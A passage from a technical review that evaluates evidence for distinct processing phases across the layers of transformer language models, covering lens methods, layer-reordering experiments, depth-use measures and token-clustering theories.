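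They tested the division by activation patching. While a model answered an MMLU question, they replaced the vector at the last position with the vector from a film review prompt at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter if they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it past a certain depth.

This test doesn't depend on the lens, and it shows that the set of possible answers is fixed at the last position at some depth. It doesn't show that the choice among them comes later, because the copied vector might already contain the choice. Patching between two MMLU questions with different answers would test this. If copying the vector transferred the answer letter only at deeper layers than it transferred the answer format, the two phases would be separate.

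In GPT2-XL, Pythia and Llama 2, the depth at which the patched answers changed matched the border found with the tuned lens. In Llama 3, the lens placed the border too late because it ranked words that were not options, such as "neutral", among the leading candidates.

The depth also varies with the word the model predicts. In Pythia and Llama 3, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at about layer 5 on average (a relative depth of 0.16), and nouns, verbs and adjectives at close to layer 20 (0.63). Common words reach the top earlier partly because they are also the default guess, but the order was similar when Gupta and colleagues measured the last time a word rose into the leading ranks.

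The layer at which a token becomes the top prediction varies just as much within factual answers of several tokens. For three-token answers in Pythia, this happened at around layer 27 for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third. In "New York City", for example, the model must recall the place to predict the first word, but "City" follows easily from "New York". So no single layer could separate guessing from refining for all of these tokens.

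### Directions that predict the next token

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) also train a tuned lens for each layer, but they study the lens itself. They write its learned matrix as $I + A_\ell$, so $A_\ell$ represents only the correction to the vector.

The matrix $A_\ell$ acts more strongly on some directions of the residual stream than on others. Lombardo and colleagues take the strongest $k$ of these directions, which they call the predictive readout subspace, and compare them with the strongest directions at the next layer:

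$$\mathrm{RSS}_{\ell} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r^{\ell}$$

The angles $\theta_r^{\ell}$ measure how far apart the two sets of directions are. The score is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. In eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the score rose in the early layers, levelled off and fell towards the end.

Lombardo and colleagues split this curve at its midpoint and draw a straight line between the ends of each half. They place a border at the layer in each half where the curve is furthest from the line. The resulting phases cover, on average, 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the layers. Lombardo and colleagues propose that the model introduces several candidate tokens in the first phase, strengthens one relative to the others in the second and, in the third, converts it into a form that the output matrix can decode.

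A method like this finds two borders in any smooth hump-shaped curve. For example, the curve $y = 1-(1-2x)^4$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 without any abrupt change. The method would place borders at depths of 0.185 and 0.815, giving phases that cover 18.5%, 63% and 18.5% of the depth. The plateau in the real models may well be meaningful, but borders found this way do not show that anything changes suddenly at its edges.

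How the phases grow with model depth is better evidence. For every ten extra layers in a Qwen2.5 model, the first phase grows by about one layer, the second by nine, and the third not at all. In OLMo2, the figures are 2.6, 6.2 and 1.1. If deeper models only stretched the same curve, all three phases would grow in proportion. The first and third phases therefore seem to need a roughly fixed number of layers, and extra depth goes mainly to the second. If so, relative depth is a poor measure of where phases begin and end.

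Two other measurements partly support the borders. The vectors' effective rank, a measure of how many directions they spread across, peaks near the first border in most of the models. After the second border, the layers' updates become up to ten times as large. But the decoded predictions don't change abruptly at either border. The table shows how often each lens's top prediction matches the model's final prediction.

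| Phase | Trained lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | Rises from 20–33% to about 35% | About 1% |
| Second | Rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Third | Continues to rise | 30–50% |

The same models appear to refine their predictions gradually when read with the trained lens, but to make most of their predictions in the last fifth of the layers when read with the logit lens. The late jump therefore probably reflects a change in how the model stores a prediction more than a sudden improvement in the prediction. Lombardo and colleagues did not intervene in the models, so they cannot show that the three groups of layers do different work.

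### A middle stage for reasoning

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose that the outer layers mainly preserve and move information, while the middle layers combine it into abstract rules. They studied Qwen3 (4B, 8B and 14B), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B solving problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

They located the middle stage with the same measure used to identify the synergistic core, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent evidence, and the doubts about that measure apply here too. This analysis also covered only ten questions.

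Zhang, Shen and colleagues' test of abstract rules doesn't depend on this measure. It uses word patterns such as ABBA, which can appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". They trained a linear probe on one set of words to identify the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on a second set that shared no words with the first. The probe transferred best in the middle layers, where the identity of the last visible word became harder to read. The middle layers thus add information about the pattern in a form that doesn't depend on the particular words.

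Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared successive steps of solutions to 50 problems and found that intrinsic dimension fell in roughly the same layers. Cheng and colleagues had found a peak there, but they compared separate prompts. Neither a high nor a low intrinsic dimension is therefore a reliable sign of a middle phase.

They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the updates of later layers. Skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. This seems to contradict Lad and colleagues, who found that removing middle layers had little effect on predictions, but a large change in a later update may leave the predicted word the same. Mathematical problems may also depend more on these layers than ordinary text does.

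In Gemma3-12B, removing the heads that scored highest for combining information reduced accuracy on GSM8K the most. Removing random heads had a moderate effect, and removing the heads that scored highest for preserving information had the smallest effect. As in the study of the synergistic core, the random heads did not come from the same layers as the high-scoring ones.

The position of the stage varies considerably between models. It spans the early to middle layers in Qwen3-4B and a broader range in Qwen3-14B. In Llama, heads of both kinds alternate across the middle layers, and the pattern in Gemma is broad and irregular. Zhang, Shen and colleagues count all five models as showing the same pattern, but they give no numerical boundaries for the stage. A peak almost anywhere away from the first and last layers would count as agreement, so this is weak evidence of a stable phase.

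### A workspace in the middle layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. The main examples come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method, called the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a vector would affect the final vectors at the same position and all later ones:

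$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_{t}^{\ell}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the output map gives a list of words the vector tends to make the model output, either next or later in the text. The tuned lens targets only the next token.

In roughly the first third of the layers, these lists are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Meaningful concepts appear in a middle band. In the final few layers, the lists change to the next word of the output, which the paper calls a "motor" regime. Within the middle band, different steps of a computation can appear at different depths. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, describes a model that silently works out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. "Nine" appears first, and "seven"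 in later layers.

The border after the first third may be partly due to the limits of the lens. An early vector passes through many more layers than a later one, so its effect on the output can vary widely between contexts. Averaging over contexts could then cancel effects that are strong in each context.

Interventions show that the concepts affect the model's output. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. When the researchers removed the most active of these concepts throughout the text, performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

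The effect is distinct, as the fourth condition requires, but it comes from removing certain directions in the vectors rather than a run of layers. It supports a division between kinds of content within the residual stream. To get evidence for a phase, researchers would have to remove the same concepts separately in the first third, the middle band and the final layers, and show that the effects differ.

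### Where the borders coincide

The table compares the schemes by relative depth. It includes Mix-Compress-Refine, the peak in intrinsic dimension and the synergistic core. Bold marks numerical borders within 0.1 of one in another row of the same column.

| Scheme | Main measures | Models | Early border | Middle border | Late border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages (Lad and colleagues) | Layer deletion, logit lens, neuron types | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | After the first layers | About 0.5 | **About 0.9** |
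| Guess-then-refine (Gupta and colleagues) | Tuned lens, patching | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and 3 | None | Usually before 0.5, fixed-answer tasks only | None |
| Readout subspace (Lombardo and colleagues) | Directions used by a trained lens | Qwen2.5, OLMo2 | **0.20** | None | **0.79** |
| Reasoning stage (Zhang, Shen and colleagues) | Synergy between heads, rule probes | Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 | Varies | None | Varies |
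| Global workspace (Anthropic) | Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 0.33 | None | Final few layers |
| Mix-Compress-Refine | Attention, entropy, vector length | Llama 3, Pythia, Qwen2 and others | **Up to 0.20** | None | **0.85** |
| Dimension peak | Intrinsic dimension | Four of five 32-layer models | **About 0.20** | About 0.63 | None |
| Synergistic core | Synergy between heads | Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 | No figure | None | No figure |

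The late border has the best support. The logit lens, the trained lens and the Jacobian lens all point to a change near the end, and so does vector length, which doesn't depend on the output matrix. We would expect some change there, because the last vector has to be in a form that the output matrix can use. The exact location is less certain. In a 32-layer model, the three numerical estimates would place the border after about layer 25, 27 or 29.

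The end of the Mix phase and the start of the peak in intrinsic dimension both have a typical depth of about 0.2, but in Llama 3 8B they are about five layers apart. The massive activation that ends the Mix phase appears in the first layer, whereas the peak begins at about layer 6. Detokenization may also end before a depth of 0.2 for most words, since Llama 2 7B joins words split into two tokens by about layer 2.

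Of the proposed borders, the one at the midpoint has the weakest support. The option-collection phase ends somewhere in the first half, which may or may not be close to the border that Lad and colleagues propose. In the readout-subspace scheme and Mix-Compress-Refine, the midpoint falls inside a long middle phase. Differences between the models studied may explain part of the disagreement. In the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, the logit lens detects almost nothing until a depth of about 0.8, so the rise that marks the third of the four stages would come much later than in GPT-2.

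## Testing whether the phases are real

The case for phases rests on four claims:

1. Layers at different depths do different work.
2. The work changes abruptly at a few depths instead of slightly at every layer.
3. Later layers build on the results of earlier ones, so the order of the phases matters.
4. The same division appears in other models and on other inputs.

Differences between layers are weak evidence of phases by themselves, because 32 layers could each do something slightly different without forming distinct groups. Researchers have tested whether the phases are real by rearranging the layers of trained models, measuring how much each layer depends on earlier ones, and comparing shallow models with deep ones.

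### Rearranging the middle layers

Lad and colleagues deleted or swapped single layers, while Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged whole blocks in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. Without retraining the model, they ran a block of middle layers in several abnormal ways, widening the block step by step until it covered nearly the whole stack. The main tests used the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and five benchmarks, with results scaled so that the intact model scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The table ranks the variants from least to most damaging.

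| Rank | Variant | What happens in the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looped parallel | All layers receive the same input, the model averages their outputs, and the average goes back in, for three passes in all |
| 2 | Random order | The layers run one after another in a shuffled order |
| 3 | Reversed | The layers run from last to first |
| 4 | Parallel | As in looped parallel, but with a single pass |
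| 5 | Skipped | No layer in the block runs |
| 6 | Repeated | Copies of the central layer replace all the others |

Running the middle layers in shuffled or reverse order worked better than skipping them, so they still contribute something useful when their input comes from a different layer than usual. Replacing them with copies of a single layer worked worse than skipping them, and scores soon fell to the level of guessing. The middle layers therefore do different work from one another, although their order matters less. Sun and colleagues investigated why repetition is so harmful and found that it pushes the vectors away from those that later layers normally receive, while skipping does not.

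The parallel variants are harder to interpret. Averaging the outputs of eight layers gives each layer an eighth of its usual influence, so a single parallel pass comes close to skipping the block. Further passes restore some of that influence, which may be why looping helps and why the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the block. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that looping helps because some layers contribute only after others have prepared their input.

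Arithmetic depends more on layer order. The parallel variant's scores fell gradually on the other benchmarks but more abruptly on GSM8K math problems. In one example, it set up the right multiplications for a shopping bill but calculated 42 × 3 as 142. Pythia 6.9B tolerated changes in layer order less well than Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

### One middle phase, or none

If the layers in a block can run in any order with little loss in performance, no layer in it depends much on another, so the block contains at most one phase. Llama 2 comes close to meeting this condition on commonsense questions, but not on mathematics.

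The block counts as a single phase only if its layers all do one kind of work. They seem to share a format, since each can use vectors that any of the others has updated. The first and last few layers do not share it. Grouping layers by the similarity of their vectors gives much the same division: in the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, layer 0, layers 1–3, the middle layers, and the last one or two layers form separate groups. But the repetition test shows that the middle layers cannot replace one another, so a shared format may be all they have in common.

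### A change at half depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a border inside the middle region. They worked mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K. They chose math problems because performance on them is especially sensitive to changes in the layers.

Layer $\ell$ adds a total update of $u^{\ell} = a^{\ell} + f^{\ell}$ to the residual stream. The size of this update relative to the length of the stream stays fairly constant through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle and grows again only in the last few layers. The drop is largest for attention. Some decline would be expected, because the stream gets longer as updates accumulate and weight decay discourages later layers from compensating with larger weights. But steady growth of the stream would cause a gradual decline rather than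 the sudden drop near the middle.

The direction of the updates changes at the same depth. A negative cosine between the update and the stream suggests that the layer erases part of what the stream already contains, a positive cosine suggests that it strengthens that content, and a cosine of zero suggests that it writes something new. The cosine is positive for a short stretch near the start, mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and turns positive around the middle. But this measure can hide new information. If the stream is $(10, 0)$ and the update is $(-1, 3)$, the cosine is −0.32, which looks like erasure, although 90% of the update's squared length lies in a new direction.

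Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time, let the effects spread upwards, and compared the new update of each later layer, $\bar{u}^{\ell}$, with the original:

$$\frac{\lVert u^{\ell} - \bar{u}^{\ell}\rVert_2}{\lVert u^{\ell}\rVert_2}$$

They recorded the largest value over all positions and prompts so that a dependence that matters only occasionally would still show up. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later layers' updates much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the model's predictions about as much. So the upper layers seem to make important adjustments to the prediction without relying much on one another.

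In another version, they skipped the layer only at positions up to a certain point and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few near the very top. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because what layer 60 writes at one position can reach later positions only through attention in layers 61 to 80, and what layer 80 writes cannot reach them at all. But the architecture doesn't require a sharp drop at the middle.

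The prediction decoded with the logit lens also starts to approach the final prediction at about this depth. The size of the updates, their direction, their effect on later tokens and the decoded prediction therefore all change together. Only the last of these measures depends on the output matrix. For this model, the evidence for a border at the midpoint is considerably stronger than the evidence from neurons and the logit lens in GPT-2 and Pythia.

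The reordering experiments don't rule out such a border. Layers that work independently can run in any order, and the layers in the second half may mostly work this way. A useful test would compare the damage from shuffling layers within each half of Llama 3.1 70B with the damage from shuffling the same number of layers across the midpoint. If the border is real, moving layers across it should do more harm.

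The position of the border varies between models. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B behave much like the 70B version. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, the contributions of the later layers shrink less. Qwen 3 32B differs more. Its early layers seem to work independently, and it starts to combine information from earlier positions only at around layer 40, where a single layer does most of the combining.

Csordás and colleagues also removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, to find pairs in which the later layer depends directly on the earlier one. Few pairs showed a strong effect across positions, and the layers in those pairs were not always close together. This fits poorly with a simple sequence in which each phase passes its finished result to the next.

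### Whether harder problems use more layers

If later layers build on earlier results, a question with four steps should make more use of the upper layers than a question with two. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, e_{\ell}}{\sum_{\ell} e_{\ell}}$$

Here $e_\ell$ is the importance of layer $\ell$, measured by how much skipping it affects later positions. In a four-layer model, importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2, while 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 3. The experiment used 20 questions for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of multi-step factual questions, and 20 for each difficulty level in MATH. The score did not rise with the number of steps or with difficulty.

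Another experiment replaced the vector at one position with an average, uninformative vector after a given layer, to test how far into the stack the model still needs the information there. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about the middle of the stack. The numbers for the later steps should have mattered until later layers if the model had worked through the calculation one step at a time. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, but the second half of the stack again seemed to add little.

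This appears to conflict with the results for prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where Lennon becomes readable before Ono. But the two names become readable only about four to nine layers apart, mostly in the first half of the stack, so an average over all layers could hide the difference. The depth score also counts only effects on later positions, while the second step happens at the last position of the prompt and mainly affects the next token. The result is therefore stronger evidence against long chains of steps than against short ones. It is consistent with the finding in *Layer-Order Inversion* that the answer to a four-step question can become readable before the first intermediate name.

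The architecture does not seem to be the cause. Small standard transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps. MoEUT, a model that applies the same layers repeatedly, showed this more clearly, especially when trained to predict only the answers. In that setting, it solved 63% of a set of longer multiplication and division problems, compared with 48% for the standard model. When both models also had to predict the questions, MoEUT solved 36% and the standard model 41%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems changed its use of depth only slightly.

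The conclusions about depth in these small models come from inspecting a few examples by hand. Even so, MoEUT shows that repeating layers can work in a model trained with repeated layers, although it ruins Llama 2's performance.

### Do phases stretch with depth?

A deeper model could use its extra layers for new kinds of work or spread the same work over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B, and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's vectors. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the larger model mostly performs the same computation in smaller steps.

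This result supports comparing models by relative depth, but it isn't evidence of phases, because a gradual process spread over more layers would give the same pattern. It also comes from a single pair of models, and exceptions at the ends of a broad diagonal can be hard to see. For example, if a 28-layer model and a 48-layer model both finished with a seven-layer phase, that phase would begin at a relative depth of 0.75 in the first and 0.85 in the second, a fairly small departure from the diagonal.

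Other studies suggest such exceptions exist. In the Qwen2.5 models that Lombardo and colleagues studied, the last phase did not grow with depth. Sun and colleagues compared the vectors in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the final group had only one layer in every model. The middle phase may therefore get longer in deeper models while the last phase stays the same length.

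### Two peaks in 80-layer models

An informal online post gives evidence against simple stretching. Its author had not released the code, so the result warrants more caution than the published ones. The author gave language models very short texts, such as "An apple", and trained probes at each layer to read properties of one object, relations between two objects, and whether analogies between two pairs of objects were valid.

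In the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, properties were most readable at layers 2–7, relations at layers 8–12 and analogies at layers 10–15, which looks like a steady progression from simple to abstract content. In the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, however, relations and analogies each peaked twice, at about layers 12–16 and 25–33. Qwen 2.5 72B, which also has 80 layers, showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek-V2.5 did not.

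If the smaller model's result for relations is scaled to 80 layers, it predicts one peak, at about layers 23–34. This is very close to the second peak, so only the earlier one is unexpected. In another experiment, about 100 words of filler followed the objects, and the probe read the vector at the last word. Information about the objects was most readable near layer 35, which suggests that the second peak is related to wider context. The author proposes that large models may have one hierarchy for short stretches of text and another for longer ones. If so, abstract content does not belong to a single phase. But a dip in a probe's accuracy could also mean that the model changes how it stores the information, without using it any less.

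### Clustering as a cause of phases

Some theories explain how phases could arise even if every layer followed the same rule. They start from the fact that attention can pull token vectors together, because it moves each one towards an average that gives similar vectors the most weight. An informal 2026 post, *Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?*, summarises one such theory by Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet. Their model treats tokens as points on a sphere and sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity, so attention can only pull tokens together.

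In this model, all tokens eventually meet at one point. If attention is sharply focused, the tokens should quickly form several clusters, which then merge slowly, one pair at a time. Between these two stages, little would change over many layers. A plot of the token vectors would show a phase there, although those layers would be no different from the rest.

The theory also predicts that a quantity called the interaction energy never falls from one layer to the next:

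$$E_{\beta} = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta \langle x_i, x_j\rangle}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\beta$ sets how sharply attention focuses. With $\beta = 1$, two equal clusters on opposite sides of the sphere have an energy of 0.77, and a single cluster has 1.36. Merging the clusters therefore raises the energy, and pushing tokens apart would lower it.

### A long plateau between entry and exit

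Because the weights in this theory are fixed, it can't explain how training would change the clustering. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, add a trained feed-forward block. "Mean-field" means that the theory follows the distribution of a very large number of tokens instead of each one. Token $i$ moves according to

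$$dX_i = P_{X_i}\Big(W_t\,\sigma(X_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{\langle X_i, A X_j\rangle} A X_j\Big)\,dt + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,dB_i$$

Depth $t$ runs continuously from 0 to $T$. The sum represents attention with a fixed matrix $A$, and $W_t\,\sigma(X_i)$ is the feed-forward block with trained weights $W_t$. The projection $P$ keeps each token on the sphere, and the last term adds random noise of strength $\varepsilon$. Training minimises a loss on the final token distribution plus a penalty on large weights, similar to weight decay.

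The penalty helps create a plateau. Attention pulls the tokens together at no cost, whereas separating them early would require large weights, and attention would pull the tokens back together before the end. It is cheaper to let the tokens cluster, do very little through most of the depth, and move them just before the output. Isobe and colleagues prove that the optimal solution satisfies

$$\Delta(t) \le C\left(e^{-at} + e^{-a(T-t)}\right)$$

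Here $\Delta(t)$ measures how far the tokens' energy is from that of a fully clustered state (Isobe and colleagues reverse the sign, so clustering lowers the energy). The constants $C$ and $a$ do not depend on the total depth $T$. If $a = 0.5$, the first term falls below 1% of its starting value after 9.2 units of depth, whether $T$ is 40 or 120. Extra depth therefore lengthens only the plateau. This fits the fixed-length final phase in Pythia and Qwen2.5 better than uniform stretching does. However, the tokens approach and leave the plateau gradually, so it has no sharp borders, and the theory does not predict a change at half depth.

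The inequality allows the tokens to leave the cluster but doesn't require it. A separate proof shows that a single step of gradient descent can be enough to push them away near the last layer, unless moving away from the clustered state would not change the loss to first order. These proofs depend on strong assumptions:

- Attention is symmetric, has one dominant direction, and uses the same matrix in every layer.
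- Training changes only the feed-forward block, whose output is a linear function of its weights.
- The tokens start with a bias towards one cluster, and the loss can vary only a little relative to the penalty.
- The noise is small but not zero, and the depth is very large.

The equation also has no causal mask, and the loss depends on the tokens as a whole rather than on the next word at each position. Isobe and colleagues checked the theory by simulating 64 tokens on a circle. In the main setting, all 20 runs showed early clustering, a plateau and a late exit, even without noise. When they increased the depth from 40 to 120, the plateau grew longer but the entry and exit stayed the same length. Strong noise weakened the clustering and the plateau. They did not measure any trained language models.

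In Qwen3-0.6B, Wang found that the rescaled token vectors spread over more directions in a middle layer than in the last one. This does not fit the predicted plateau, where clustered tokens should spread over fewer directions. But Wang measured tokens from many texts together, so the tokens of each text could still have formed their own clusters.

### Clusters in GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT

*Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?* tests the theory with fixed weights on four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and two sizes of ALBERT. ALBERT is especially relevant because it applies one trained layer repeatedly, so a plateau there can't come from differences in weights between layers. The test rescales every token vector to length 1 and measures, at each layer, the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

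| Prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Tokens form clusters | Confirmed in every model |
| Clusters persist over several layers | Confirmed |
| The interaction energy never falls | Contradicted in every model |
| Vectors with more dimensions collapse faster | Contradicted by the two ALBERT models |

The degree of clustering varied widely between models. On long prompts, the share of similar pairs reached about 87–97% in the smallest GPT-2 and nearly 100% in ALBERT-base, but it stayed below 30% in ALBERT-xlarge even after 48 repetitions of the layer. According to the theory, ALBERT-xlarge should have collapsed faster than ALBERT-base, because its vectors have 2,048 numbers rather than 768.

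The evidence for clusters is weaker than it appears in the table, because a high cosine can come from a component that all tokens share. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared component of length 4 and an individual component of length 1, with all these components at right angles to each other. Every pair then has a cosine of 16/17, or about 0.94, even though the individual components are unrelated. Subtracting the average vector before counting pairs would remove this problem.

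The main test for a plateau is also lenient. It requires only three consecutive layers in which the share of similar pairs varies by less than 10% of its mean, so a curve that rises by 4% per layer would pass. Two other measures compare the tokens' similarities and nearest neighbours from layer to layer. They give better support for a plateau because they stay stable at about the same depths.

The falls in energy are good evidence against purely attractive dynamics. They don't necessarily contradict the version of the theory that includes a trained feed-forward block, which allows tokens to separate near the output. Testing that version would require checking whether the energy falls mainly in the last layers.

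The post attributes the speed of collapse to the largest eigenvalue of the value matrix, which is 1.278 in ALBERT-xlarge, and estimates that this model would need about 75 repetitions to collapse. The estimate is clearly wrong, because the formula behind it, $\log 0.9 / \log 1.278$, equals −0.43.

Several other results are provisional, including the ratio between the time clusters take to form and the time they take to merge. A result about attention in GPT-2 is on hold because the causal mask alone could produce it. According to the summary, an untrained ALBERT does not form clusters, but the conclusion lists this control as unfinished. Without it, the clusters in ALBERT could come from the architecture rather than from training.
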